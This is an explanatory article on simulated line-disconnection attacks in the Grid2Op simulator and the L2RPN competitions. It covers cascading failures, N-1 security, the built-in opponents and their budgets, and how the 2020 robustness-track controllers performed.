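# Line-disconnection attacks on power-grid controllers in Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

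## How the loss of one line can bring down a simulated grid

A line-disconnection attack tests a computer program that operates an electricity grid, known as a controller and often called an agent in papers. In a simulation, an attacker takes a transmission line out of service for a set time, and the controller has to keep the rest of the grid running without it. Researchers run these tests on benchmark models rather than live networks, using Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that operates the French transmission grid. They also run them in Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that RTE started in 2019.

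The main danger in losing one line is that the power it was carrying moves to other lines and can overload them.

### Lines, limits and rerouted power

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from generators to the places that consume it. Its lines meet at substations, where generators and loads also connect (a load is the combined demand of a town, for example). The voltage is high because the same power then needs less current, and the heat produced in a wire grows with the square of the current.

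Heating also limits how much current a line can carry. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a line with too much current expands and sags until electricity can jump from it to the ground. The paper attributes the 2003 blackout in North America to this. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and protection equipment disconnects the line if the current stays above it. Stress on a line is usually measured by its loading, ρ, which is the current divided by the thermal limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

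Power divides among all the available paths, with more flowing along those of lower resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen town. When a line disconnects, the generators still produce and the towns still consume what they did a moment before, so the remaining lines have to carry the same total. One of them may now be above its limit. If protection disconnects that line too, the rest carry still more, and the process can continue until part of the grid loses power. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

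An operator has several ways to stop such a collapse. Kelly and colleagues rank them by cost, starting with the cheapest: switching lines in or out, splitting or joining the connections inside a substation, changing generators' output from their schedule (redispatch), and, as a last resort, cutting off customers. The first two are called topology actions. According to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026), they are cheap because the circuit breakers are already there and often withstand tens of thousands of operations, whereas generators must be paid to change their plans. A topology action can also shift flows across the whole grid, while a change at one power station acts more locally. This wide reach makes topology actions hard to use well, because their effects are nonlinear and often counterintuitive.

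### The task in Grid2Op and L2RPN

Grid2Op models grid operation as a turn-based game in which each turn, or step, covers five minutes of simulated time. At each step, the controller observes the flow on every line, demand and generation at every substation, and which lines are out and for how long. It may then switch a line, rearrange a substation, redispatch generators, or do nothing. Some versions also let it use batteries or limit wind and solar output. It can simulate an action's effect before taking it. The observation includes upcoming planned maintenance, but future demand is uncertain, and other outages, including those caused by the simulator's built-in attacker, come without warning.

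The first L2RPN competition, in 2019, used a grid with 14 substations. Later ones used a standard research network with 118 substations and a 36-substation portion of it. The number of possible actions grows quickly with grid size. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 70,000 discrete actions for the 2020 competition, plus 40 continuous settings for generation. A scenario in that competition ran for a week, or 2,016 steps. The format is still in use and changing. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) uses several controllers acting together instead of one.

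The controller's task is mostly to keep power flows within limits, minute by minute. In the early competitions, the simulator itself handled voltage and the second-by-second balance of supply and demand. It does not model what happens in the milliseconds after a fault.

### When a line trips, and when the scenario ends

Grid2Op simulates protection equipment with two rules, one for lasting overloads and one for extreme overloads. The thresholds are configurable and vary between experiments. In the benchmark for the 2026 competition, a line trips, meaning that it disconnects automatically, when its loading ρ stays above 1 for more than three consecutive steps. It trips at once if ρ goes above 2 (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*).

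The controller has about 15 minutes to respond to a moderate overload. If the flow falls to the limit or below for even one step, the overload counter resets to zero, giving the controller more time.

The default allowance on Grid2Op's *Parameters* page is two steps. A controller that copes with one allowance may not cope with a different one.

Other rules limit how fast the controller can respond. In the 2026 benchmark, it must wait three steps before acting again on the same line or substation, a delay known as the cooldown. By default, Grid2Op also permits only one line switch and one substation change per step across the whole grid; the 2026 competition permits one of each per step in each of three regions. A line disconnected by protection stays out for ten steps (50 minutes) by default, and an attacked line stays out for as long as the attack lasts.

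Grid2Op ends the scenario early, with a "game over", if a load or a generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate pieces, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. In the 2026 benchmark, an impossible redispatch also ends the scenario, for instance when the generators cannot change output fast enough to keep supply equal to demand. Researchers commonly call any of these outcomes a blackout, even if only one town is cut off.

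### A cascade with three lines

Suppose that one region of a grid sends 240 MW to another over three parallel lines, A, B and C, with no other connection between the regions. The lines are electrically identical, so each carries 80 MW. Their thermal limits differ, though: 100 MW for A and B, and 125 MW for C, which perhaps runs through a windier valley and cools better. (Grid2Op works with current. Megawatts are close enough here, as long as voltages stay near normal.)

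| | Line A (limit 100 MW) | Line B (limit 100 MW) | Line C (limit 125 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 80 MW, ρ = 0.80 | 80 MW, ρ = 0.80 | 80 MW, ρ = 0.64 |
| After the loss of A | out | 120 MW, ρ = 1.20 | 120 MW, ρ = 0.96 |
| After B trips | out | out | 240 MW, ρ = 1.92 |
| After C trips | out | out | out |

An attacker disconnects line A. Its 80 MW divides equally between lines B and C, which now carry 120 MW each. That load is just within C's limit but 20% over B's, so B's overload counter starts.

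This three-step period is the first in which a controller could act. It needs to cut the transfer between the regions by only 40 MW, from 240 to 200 MW, to bring B back to its limit. It can do this by lowering generation by 40 MW on the sending side and raising it by 40 MW on the receiving side, if the generators can change output that quickly. A real grid or a larger benchmark would usually have other paths as well, and rearranging a substation might shift some of the flow onto them at almost no cost.

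If the controller does nothing, B trips and C carries all 240 MW. C's loading is then 1.92, just below the level at which it would trip immediately, so a separate overload allowance starts for C and the controller has a second chance to act. It now has to cut the transfer by 115 MW, to 125 MW, whereas a 40 MW cut would have been enough before B tripped. Reconnecting B would help, but Grid2Op's default delay keeps B out for ten steps, and C's allowance is only three. When C trips, the regions separate and the scenario ends, about half an hour after the loss of a line that was running at 80% of its limit.

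There is a second period only because C has the higher limit. If C's limit had been 100 MW, B and C would have become overloaded together, their counters would have run out at the same step, and the controller would have had one chance instead of two.

Cascades also happen on the benchmark grids without an attacker. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, ran several controllers through 100 three-week scenarios on the 14-substation grid. In one scenario, the grid collapsed around step 500 under a controller that never acts, when a single overloaded line set off a cascade. A trained controller kept the grid running in the same scenario until about step 3,700, then failed in a similar way.

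### Calculating where the flow will go

The 120 MW in the table came from symmetry. For a grid with loops and unequal lines, engineers use the line-outage distribution factor, which is the fraction of a lost line's flow that shifts to another given line.

Call the lost line e and the other line ℓ. Imagine sending one extra megawatt into the grid at one end of e and taking it out at the other end, while e is still in service. Part of that megawatt travels over e itself, and the rest goes around it. Write s(e) for the share on e and s(ℓ) for the share on ℓ. The factor is then

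L(ℓ, e) = s(ℓ) / (1 − s(e))

and the flow on ℓ after the loss is

new flow on ℓ = old flow on ℓ + L(ℓ, e) × old flow on e.

With three identical parallel lines, each carries a third of the extra megawatt. When A is lost, the factor for B is (1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. The new flow on B is 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 120 MW, as in the table.

The factors depend on which lines are in service. Once A is out, B and C each take half of the extra megawatt, so the factor for C on the loss of B is (1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1, and losing B raises the flow on C to 120 + 120 = 240 MW. A controller that still used the old factor of 0.5 would predict 180 MW and a loading of 1.44, which is far too low. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found this problem in their own controller. On the competition platform, it kept using the initial grid's factors because the code read them from an object that the platform did not update.

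When C is the only line left, it carries the whole megawatt, so the denominator is zero and the factor is undefined. It should be undefined, because losing C splits the grid and leaves no other path for the flow.

The formula uses the "DC approximation", a linear simplification of the physics that ignores voltage variation, power lost in transmission, and reactive power, which sustains voltages in an alternating-current grid but does no useful work. The formula is fast enough to screen many possible line losses, but a controller that relies on it near a limit should check the result with a full power-flow calculation. Krame Kadurha and colleagues run this check before their controller adopts any action that the factors suggest.

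### N-1 security, and acting before or after

Every line in the example was well within its limit before the attack, yet losing A brought the system down. Grid operators guard against this with a stricter standard called N-1 security. A grid with N elements is N-1 secure if flows, voltages and frequency all stay within limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator.

The three lines meet the standard only up to a transfer of 200 MW, because after the loss of any one line, at least one of the remaining two has a limit of 100 MW and carries half of the total. At 240 MW, the system is safe only while all three lines are in service.

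An operator can deal with the missing 40 MW before or after a line fails. Preventive control lowers the transfer to 200 MW in advance, which is safe but means running more expensive generators to guard against an outage that may never happen. With corrective control, the operator leaves the transfer at 240 MW and prepares to cut it quickly if a line fails. This adds no cost when no line fails, but it depends entirely on finding and carrying out the right action before B trips. Kelly and colleagues describe real operators as working ahead of time, with remedies already in place for the next possible loss. Han and colleagues also count switching after the loss as a way of securing a grid to the N-1 standard, so the literature differs slightly on when the remedy must be applied.

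The basic L2RPN game does not require N-1 security. A controller loses only if the grid fails, so without sudden outages it can run close to the limits for days without penalty. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of the field, makes this point and presents the built-in attacker as the addition that forces controllers to act more securely. However, an attacker tests only the losses it happens to cause. Full N-1 security on the 118-bus grid of 2026 would mean checking every action under consideration against the loss of each of the grid's 186 lines and each of its generators.

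### What kinds of controller there are

The simplest controller does nothing. Researchers include it to show how hard the scenarios are without any help. The next simplest reconnects lines when the rules permit it and takes no other action. Rule-based controllers, or expert systems, follow procedures written by people, such as trying a short list of known remedies whenever a line nears its limit. Optimising controllers solve a mathematical problem at each step, typically to find the cheapest change in generation that brings the flows back within limits.

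Learned controllers get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program observes the state of the grid, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well things went. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is a neural network in most recent work. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. Training takes place in a simulator because trial and error on a live grid would be unacceptable.

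The designer has to choose the reward, which need not be the score used to rank competition entries. Dmitruka and Freivalds, for example, rewarded spare line capacity and longer survival, and penalised overloads and illegal actions. Assigning blame for failures is also difficult, because a switching decision on Monday may make a failure on Wednesday unavoidable, and the training procedure has to infer this from the rewards alone.

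In the same 100 scenarios, which included no attacks, the do-nothing controller lasted the full three weeks 3 times and the trained neural network 37 times. A small decision tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted to the network's choices in stressed situations did so 59 times. They suspect that the network had not finished training and still sometimes picked poor actions, while the tree always picked the same action.

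In practice the categories overlap. Most learned controllers in L2RPN do nothing until a line passes a warning threshold, reconnect lines by a fixed rule, and simulate their top few candidate actions before choosing one. Van der Sar and colleagues found that only one of the competition solutions they reviewed, a joint winner from 2019, relied purely on what it had learned, without the simulation function. Entries without any learning have also done well, taking second and third place in 2022. So when a paper reports that a "learned" controller survived an attack, the rules around it may be part of the reason.

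Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran an optimiser by itself through 764 scenarios with attacks. It completed 70, fewer than half of the 152 completed by a controller that did nothing. Most of its failures came from impossible redispatch requests, not overloaded lines. The optimiser was still valuable as part of their full controller, which simulated its proposals before using them and completed 706 scenarios. A controller that only reconnected lines completed 92, also fewer than doing nothing, because of a peculiarity of that benchmark's attacker.

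### The competition score

L2RPN competitions usually score a controller from -100 to 100, based on the cost of operating the grid over a scenario, with a heavy charge for a blackout. For the 2020 competition, Marot and colleagues set the score at -100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching the do-nothing controller, 80 for completing the scenario, and 100 for completing it and cutting the operating cost by a further 20%. The leaderboard showed the average over 24 week-long scenarios. In 2026 the organisers kept a similar scale for operating cost and added a term for the use of renewable energy.

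Two controllers can therefore have the same average score of 40 with records that are very different to an operator. One might complete half of its scenarios at 80 points each and do no better than the do-nothing controller in the others. Another might last well beyond the do-nothing controller every time without completing a single week. The score is therefore not the percentage of scenarios completed.

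## How Grid2Op models an attacker

The attacker in Grid2Op, called an opponent, is a second program that runs alongside the controller and can disconnect lines. The simulator comes with several opponents, each with a fixed rule for when to attack and which line to disconnect. A separate part of the simulator checks every attack against limits on its length, frequency and cost. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* list no changes to the opponents from version 1.10.3 to version 1.12.3, which came out in February 2026.

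### One step with an opponent present

The controller submits its action first. Grid2Op checks the action, replaces it with "do nothing" if it breaks the rules, and loads the demand, generation and maintenance for the next five minutes. The opponent acts after these steps.

The opponent receives the last observation, the controller's action, the upcoming changes to the grid, its own remaining budget, and a flag that shows whether its previous attack failed. It can have more information than the controller because it can look one step ahead in the demand data and it receives the controller's latest decision before that decision takes effect.

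The built-in opponents barely use this advantage. Most only check which attackable lines are in service and, in some cases, how heavily loaded those lines are. This is consistent with *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020), which describes the 2020 competition's opponent as having the same observation as the controller.

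The opponent returns an attack and a duration in steps. If it gives no duration, the attack usually lasts as long as the rules allow. The simulator adds the attack to the controller's action and then calculates the new power flows. The outage first appears in the controller's next observation, so the controller cannot respond until the following step.

Because of this order, opponents that favour heavily loaded lines choose using the loadings from before the controller's action, so a line that the controller has just relieved still counts as heavily loaded.

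During an ordinary attack, the simulator rejects any attempt to reconnect the line, and the controller's observation includes a countdown of the steps left. When the countdown reaches zero, the line stays disconnected until the controller reconnects it, so the outage can last longer than the attack.

### Why the opponent has limits

An attacker without restrictions could make any controller fail. In Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling*, RTE's developers give the example of an attacker that disconnects every line supplying one load, which ends the scenario no matter what the controller does. They consider this unfair. It would also be a useless test, because good and bad controllers would get the same result. Omnes and colleagues add that a problem with unrestricted attacks would be too unrealistic and probably impossible to solve.

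The experimenter decides which lines the opponent may attack, how long an attack can last, how often attacks can happen, and how large a budget the opponent has. Grid2Op applies these limits in a fixed order at every step. If an attack is already under way, it continues and the opponent makes no new decision. If the last attack was too recent, no new attack starts. Otherwise, the opponent may propose an attack, which the simulator cancels if it would last longer than the maximum or exceed the available budget.

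Grid2Op also checks the type of attack, and stops with an error if an opponent that may only disconnect lines returns a different type of action.

### The budget in the 2020 competition

The 2020 robustness competition, in which the opponent attacked one line at a time, used these settings:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable lines | 10 | The only lines the opponent may disconnect |
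| Attack duration | 48 steps | Four hours |
| Attack interval | 288 steps | One attack per 24 hours |
| Budget gained per step | 0.16667 | 48 units every 288 steps |
| Initial budget | 144 | Enough for three attacks |

Grid2Op calculates the cost of an attack as the number of lines plus the number of substations it affects, and applies that cost at every step of the attack. Disconnecting one line therefore costs 1 per step, and a four-hour attack on one line, which lasts 48 steps, costs 48 in total. Omnes and colleagues put the cost of any attack at 1, which could be misread as the total.

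The opponent must have all 48 units before it starts an attack, even though the simulator deducts them one at a time and the budget keeps growing during the attack. The budget grows by 0.16667 units per step, which is 48 divided by the 288 steps in a day, rounded up slightly, so each day adds enough for one attack.

With these numbers, the budget never prevents an attack. The interval rule limits the opponent to about one attack every 288 steps, and the income over that period covers the cost, so the initial 144 units remain as a reserve. A comment next to the initial budget in Grid2Op suggests that the designers meant to delay the first attack until midday on the first day (144 steps is 12 hours), but 144 units are more than enough for an attack at the first step. An initial budget of 24 would have produced the delay, because it would have taken 144 steps of income to reach the 48 units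 an attack costs.

In Grid2Op's code, the interval works more like a daily allowance than the minimum time between two attacks that the documentation describes. If the opponent attacks at the end of the first day, it can attack again as soon as those four hours are over. If it attacks at the start of the first day, it has to wait until the second.

Grid2Op has two other budget classes. One gives every attack an infinite cost, and Grid2Op uses it to disable the opponent. The other gives every attack zero cost, and Grid2Op includes a warning against using it with an opponent that can act.

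### Random attacks with equal chances

The simplest active opponent is RandomLineOpponent. It attacks as soon as the limits allow, for the maximum duration, and picks a line at random from the attackable lines that are in service.

In any single attack, each eligible line has the same chance of being disconnected, because Grid2Op's source code gives the random draw no weights. Over a whole scenario the totals can still be uneven, because a line that is already out cannot be drawn. Papers usually describe the choice of line as uniform, but a note in Grid2Op describes the opponent as disconnecting lines "randomly (but not uniformly!)".

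The attacks come at fixed times. In the developers' example for the 14-substation grid, the opponent starts with no budget and gains 0.5 units per step. An attack requires 48 units, so the first comes at step 96, eight hours into the scenario. The interval rule then allows attacks at steps 288, 576, 864 and so on, at the same time every day. A controller that trains against this opponent could learn the timetable and prepare in a way that would not help against an outage at a different hour.

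### Attacks weighted by unusual loading

WeightedRandomOpponent, the opponent in the 2020 competition, makes the timing of attacks less predictable. When the rules next permit an attack, Grid2Op draws its starting time uniformly from the following 288 steps. Successive attacks can therefore start between four and nearly 48 hours apart.

The opponent gives each attackable line that is in service a weight:

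weight = current loading / usual loading

and picks a line with probability proportional to its weight. Omnes and colleagues wanted attacks that were dangerous but also spread fairly evenly over the lines, hence the division by usual loading.

Because of this division, the opponent favours lines that are busier than usual, which may not be the ones closest to their limits. In the 2020 settings, one line has a usual loading of 0.6 and another has 0.2. Suppose the first is at 0.6 and the second has risen to 0.4. Their weights are then 1 and 2, so the opponent is twice as likely to disconnect the second line, at 40% of its limit, as the first, at 60%. If the other eight lines are at their usual loadings, the total weight is 11, so the opponent has an 18% chance of choosing the second line and a 9% chance of choosing each of the others.

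### Random waits and a ranking of lines

GeometricOpponent also varies how long attacks last. Grid2Op draws all the waiting times and durations at the start of each scenario, so the controller's actions cannot change the schedule. By default, attacks start 24 hours apart on average and last at least two hours, with an average of four.

The wait between the end of one attack and the start of the next averages 20 hours, or 240 steps. It follows a geometric distribution, so the chance of an attack starting is 1 in 240 at every step of the wait. About 5% of waits last an hour or less, and about 30% last more than a day. Each attack lasts a fixed two hours plus a random time that averages another two hours, and about 13% of attacks last more than six hours. The general limit on duration has to be high enough to allow these durations, or the simulator will cancel the longer attacks.

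When an attack is due, the opponent ranks the attackable lines in service by loading. With n lines, the least loaded has rank k = 0 and the most loaded has rank k = n − 1. Each line's weight is

weight = r^(k / (n − 1))

where r is the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities, 4 by default. For six lines, the weights add up to about 13.39 and give these probabilities:

| Rank by loading | Weight | Probability of attack |
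|---|---|---|
| 0 (least loaded) | 1.00 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 1.32 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 1.74 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 2.30 | 17.2% |
| 4 | 3.03 | 22.6% |
| 5 (most loaded) | 4.00 | 29.9% |

Choosing among the six lines with equal probability would give each a 16.7% chance of being attacked. The ranking makes the most loaded line the most likely target, but seven in ten attacks still hit one of the other five.

The formula does not account for how far apart the loadings are. The most heavily loaded line has a 29.9% chance of attack whether it is at 95% of its limit and the next line is at 50%, or the two are at 51% and 50%. The formula also does not adjust for a line's usual loading, so a line that always carries a heavy load will receive more than its share of attacks throughout the scenario. If every attackable line is already out of service when an attack is due, the opponent cancels that attack.

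### One opponent for each region

GeometricOpponentMultiArea divides the attackable lines into regions and runs a separate GeometricOpponent in each. Each opponent makes its own random draws, so attacks can keep several lines out at the same time, but no more than one per region.

Under the default settings, each region is under attack roughly a sixth of the time. With three regions attacked independently, at least one attacked line is out about 42% of the time, at least two about 7%, and all three less than 0.5%.

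For the multi-area opponent, Grid2Op combines the current disconnections into one attack and sends it again at every step with a duration of one step. The budget check therefore covers only one step, and the countdown in the controller's observation no longer shows how long an outage will last. The program stops with an error if the general interval is too long to allow an attack at every step.

### Replaying recorded attacks

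FromEpisodeDataOpponent replays the attacks from a saved scenario at the steps where they were recorded. Grid2Op requires the demand and generation data to come from the same recording and the attack interval to be one step. The developers recommend making the recording with a controller that does nothing, or at least one that does not change generation or storage.

Replaying recorded attacks is useful for comparing controllers because each one faces the same attacks. Using the same random seed does not guarantee this when the opponent's attack probabilities depend on line loadings, since each controller changes the power flows. However, recorded attacks target lines that were heavily loaded under the original controller, and a new controller may have moved the power to other lines.

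### An opponent that always picks the worst line

All of these opponents sample from the possible outages, whereas N-1 security requires the grid to withstand every one of them. The direct way to check this is to simulate each outage separately, and the developers sketch how to do so in Grid2Op. For each line, the user starts the scenario with that line disconnected, runs it to the end without letting the controller reconnect the line, and notes whether any other line reaches its limit. If no run fails, the grid is secure with that controller's help.

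Each run is equivalent to a test against an opponent that attacks one particular line. An "oracle opponent" is the developers' term for one that could always identify the worst line for a given controller. One run against it could replace the whole set, because a controller that survived its attack would also have survived the loss of any other line on the list.

Omnes and colleagues express a similar idea as a game in which the controller tries to maximise its expected reward and the opponent tries to minimise it. A controller that is robust against the best possible opponent is also robust against all the others.

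Finding the worst line is as hard as the original problem. An oracle could simulate every outage before it attacks, but that saves no work. If outages can begin at any step, a week-long scenario with ten attackable lines and 2,016 steps has 20,160 combinations of line and starting step. The developers accept that an oracle is very hard to find in practice and describe the built-in opponents as heuristics for finding the worst attack.

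Loading is an imperfect guide to that choice. In the earlier example with three parallel lines, the controller had two chances to act after the loss of A. Losing C would put both A and B at 120% of their limits, so they would trip together and the controller would have only one chance. C is therefore the worst line to lose, although it has the lowest loading. GeometricOpponent would attack it 14% of the time.

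The length of an outage also matters, because a grid can be N-1 secure at every step and still fail during a long attack. The developers give the example of a battery that can make up for a lost line while it has charge but may run out before the line comes back. An opponent that holds a line out for four hours tests for this kind of failure, which checking each step separately would miss.

### What the rules leave out

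The built-in opponents attack only lines, so they never test the loss of a generator. A fault at a real substation can also disconnect several pieces of equipment at once. The simulator's cost formula allows for attacks on substations, but no opponent that chooses its own targets attacks them.

Real outages also often share a cause. A storm can damage several lines in the same area within an hour, and a deliberate attacker could choose lines that back each other up. The multi-area opponent produces simultaneous outages only by coincidence, because it draws attack times separately for each region. GeometricOpponent's constant chance of attack is also unrealistic as a model of weather, because it makes an attack as likely in calm conditions as in a storm.

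During an ordinary attack, the controller in the 2020 competition could see from the countdown exactly how many steps remained until it could reconnect the line. After a real fault, an operator may have only a rough estimate of the repair time. A cyberattack might also falsify measurements, but the opponents only disconnect equipment, so the controller could trust its observation of the grid.

Perhaps the biggest omission is that none of the opponents learns. If an outage causes a controller to fail every time, the opponent is no more likely to try it in the next scenario. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent but did not, because they would have needed reliable and varied controllers to train it against. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) did train one with reinforcement learning. It disconnects lines, observes the effect on the controller, and learns which attacks work.

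## The 2020 robustness competition: random attacks on ten lines

The first L2RPN competition with an attacker took place in the second half of 2020. RTE and its partners organised it for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and divided it into two tracks. The adaptability track tested how controllers handled changing shares of renewable energy. The robustness track tested controllers against Grid2Op's weighted random opponent, which disconnected one of ten lines for four hours each day.

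The robustness track used the 36-substation portion of the 118-substation research network. This grid has 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 loads, and a controller can choose from 66,918 topology actions, according to *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). Zhou, Zeng and colleagues won both tracks for the Chinese technology company Baidu.

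According to the competition's official page, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the organisers disclosed the opponent in advance and hid only the test scenarios, so entrants knew what kind of attacks to expect. From August to late October, teams could submit a controller up to 20 times a day and see its score on one hidden set of weeks. The organisers then ran each team's last submission once on a new set of 24 weeks, two from each month, and ranked the teams by their scores. A controller had 30 minutes for the whole set, or about 37 milliseconds per step on average, which was too little time to simulate tens of thousands of actions whenever a line came near its limit.

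All ten attackable lines also go out of service for planned maintenance. Omnes and colleagues chose them to keep the competition from being too hard, since a controller would already have seen the grid without each line during training, though with advance notice of the outage.

### A game with one side fixed

Omnes and colleagues start from the game between controller and opponent described in the previous section. Write π for the controller's policy, ψ for the opponent's, and R for the reward that the controller receives at each step. The best policies, π* and ψ*, are each defined in terms of the other:

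π* maximises the expected sum of R over the scenario, given ψ*

ψ* minimises the expected sum of R over the scenario, given π*

A competition cannot easily use ψ*, because ψ* would have to change every time a team improved its controller. The organisers needed an opponent that they could choose in advance and use for every team. Using a fixed opponent gives up the game's main guarantee, because a controller that withstands one opponent may still fail against another.

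They also did not want the most dangerous attacks alone. An opponent that always hit the same weak line would be easy to predict and, in their view, unrealistic. They therefore added a second term to the opponent's objective, which became to minimise

expected sum of R + μ × δ

where δ is the difference between the number of attacks on the most-attacked line and on the least-attacked line, and μ sets how much that difference matters. In a week with seven attacks, δ is 7 if they all hit one line and 1 if they hit seven different lines. It cannot be 0, because seven attacks cannot be shared equally among ten lines.

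The weighted random opponent is a hand-designed approximation to this objective, and its sampling rule does not include μ.

One attack a day also leaves at least three of the ten lines unattacked in any week. The full test set contains at most 168 attacks, or about 17 per line. A controller with a serious weakness to one outage at the evening peak may therefore never face that outage during testing.

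### How the leading controllers worked

About 15 teams scored above 25, the level of the organisers' own expert system. Marot and colleagues list the top five scores as 59.26, 46.89, 44.62, 43.16 and 41.38. Four of these five controllers used reinforcement learning. The fifth-placed one simulated useful topology actions from an ordered list. It finished only 5.5 points behind second place, so the winner was the only learned controller with a large lead over it.

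The winner appears as rl_agent on the leaderboard and as rl_agnet in Omnes and colleagues' paper. When the grid needs attention, the winner's neural network assigns a probability to every action on a reduced list. The controller then simulates the 100 most probable actions, discards those that break a rule, and takes the one that leaves the lowest loading on the most heavily loaded line.

The simulation step makes the network hard to train. Most reinforcement learning methods work out how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the result, and they cannot trace that effect through a simulator that picks one winner from a list. Zhou and colleagues used evolution strategies, which need only the final result. The method makes n copies of the network, adds random noise ε to the parameters of each, runs every copy on the grid, and records its total reward r. It then moves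 the parameters θ towards the noise that did well:

new θ = old θ + α × (1 / nσ) × sum of (r × ε) over the copies

where α sets the size of the move and σ the size of the noise. The price is computing time. Each round took 10,000 simulated scenarios and about an hour on 500 processors, and good performance took around a hundred rounds. According to Marot and colleagues, the reward was simply how long the controller lasted. They also report that the Baidu team had been stuck at about 45 points, like its rivals, until it introduced this training ten days before the end.

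Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the controller's performance came from simulating many candidate actions. With one candidate, it did about as well as earlier learned controllers, and it improved steadily as the number grew. They then tested networks that had been trained with different numbers of candidates, giving each network 100. Those trained with more candidates still did better, which suggests that the network had learned to propose good actions and was not just benefiting from a longer search.

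The second-placed controller, binbinchen, came from Huawei. Its developers first searched the full set of actions greedily, always taking the one with the best immediate result, and kept the 208 that proved useful. A program that searched only those 208 scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate that program scored about 40, and further training with an ordinary reinforcement learning method raised its score to nearly 50. This last stage was meant to teach the network to plan, since a greedy search looks only one step ahead.

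The third-place entry, lujixiang, came from the State Grid Corporation of China. It estimates the long-term value of each of 885 actions and simulates the best few. Van der Sar and colleagues say it also combines two learned controllers with different strategies. Most of the leading entries returned the grid to its original layout when they could, in addition to following the usual fixed rules for quiet periods and reconnection.

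### Where they failed

In nine of the 24 weeks, all of the top three controllers failed. Most of these weeks fell in the colder months, when consumption is higher and the lines have less spare capacity for rerouted power. Marot and colleagues judged that topology actions alone might have been enough in four of the nine weeks. Three others would have needed redispatch as well. The remaining two looked nearly impossible to survive without controlling voltage or cutting off some demand, neither of which the competition allowed.

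One of those two, a week in December, also contains the best performance they describe. At six in the morning the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of one corner of the grid. Its power moved to smaller lines nearby, and several became overloaded as demand rose until ten. Only rl_agnet got through the four hours. It took 20 actions at seven substations, including sequences of three to five that worked only in combination. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman, because people find combinations of more than three actions difficult to study.

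The same controller then failed under a later attack that, they write, a human operator could most probably have handled. This seems to conflict with their verdict that the week was nearly impossible. Perhaps a person would have survived that attack and lost the grid later, but they do not say so. They conclude that such a program is better suited to assisting an operator than to running a grid alone. Marot (2022) repeated the point about a year later in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, describing the controllers as still far from nearly perfect autonomous operation.

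### Scores with and without attacks

A competition held a few months earlier, for the World Congress on Computational Intelligence (WCCI), used the same grid without an opponent. Omnes and colleagues ran controllers from both competitions on both sets of tests, along with two baselines: a controller that does nothing, and reco_powerline, which only reconnects lines.

| Controller | Competition it came from | Score without attacks | Score with attacks | Drop |
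|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | NeurIPS (attacks) | 71.21 | 61.05 | 10.16 |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS (attacks) | 63.97 | 52.42 | 11.55 |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS (attacks) | 73.73 | 45.00 | 28.73 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI (no attacks) | 58.21 | 19.10 | 39.11 |
| reco_powerline | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 | 14.99 |
| Do nothing | Baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores with attacks differ from those on the final leaderboard, where binbinchen, for example, scored 46.89. Different scenarios or different random attacks could explain the difference.

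The drops in the last column probably understate the damage that the attacks did, because the score is relative. A score of zero means matching the do-nothing controller in the same test, and attacks presumably make that controller fail sooner. A controller that lost as much as the do-nothing controller would therefore show little or no drop.

The table still shows that zenghsh3, the controller from the competition without attacks, lost two-thirds of its score when the attacks began, while rl_agnet and binbinchen lost less than a fifth of theirs. All three NeurIPS controllers also beat zenghsh3 when there were no attacks. Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training, in which an attacker disturbs the grid while the controller learns, made the controllers more robust. Marot and colleagues are firmer, writing that an opponent in training led to a more robust and better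 controller.

### Did exposure to attacks make the difference?

The evidence for this is weak, mainly because zenghsh3 is the only strong controller from the competition without attacks. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reach a full conclusion from one case.

The comparison also mixes the effect of exposure to attacks with that of ordinary progress. Marot and colleagues note that zenghsh3 was Baidu's entry too, and van der Sar and colleagues think it was probably a forerunner of rl_agnet, because the team's name matches the account name of one of rl_agnet's programmers. If so, the two rows compare an early version of a controller with a later one, and some of the 42-point gap under attack must come from Baidu's improvements to it. Baidu had several more months to work on the later version and introduced a training method that Marot and colleagues credit with ten points.

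The permitted actions may have differed as well. Omnes and colleagues describe the opponent as the only major difference between the competitions, but according to van der Sar and colleagues, the WCCI competition allowed only topology actions, while NeurIPS also allowed redispatch. Redispatch changes generation, which gives a controller another way to survive an attack. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because binbinchen, which Marot and colleagues describe as using topology actions, held up nearly as well as rl_agnet. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) describes a later controller that also did without redispatch. Using 240 topology actions, it scored 61.48 on the same attacked weeks, slightly above rl_agnet.

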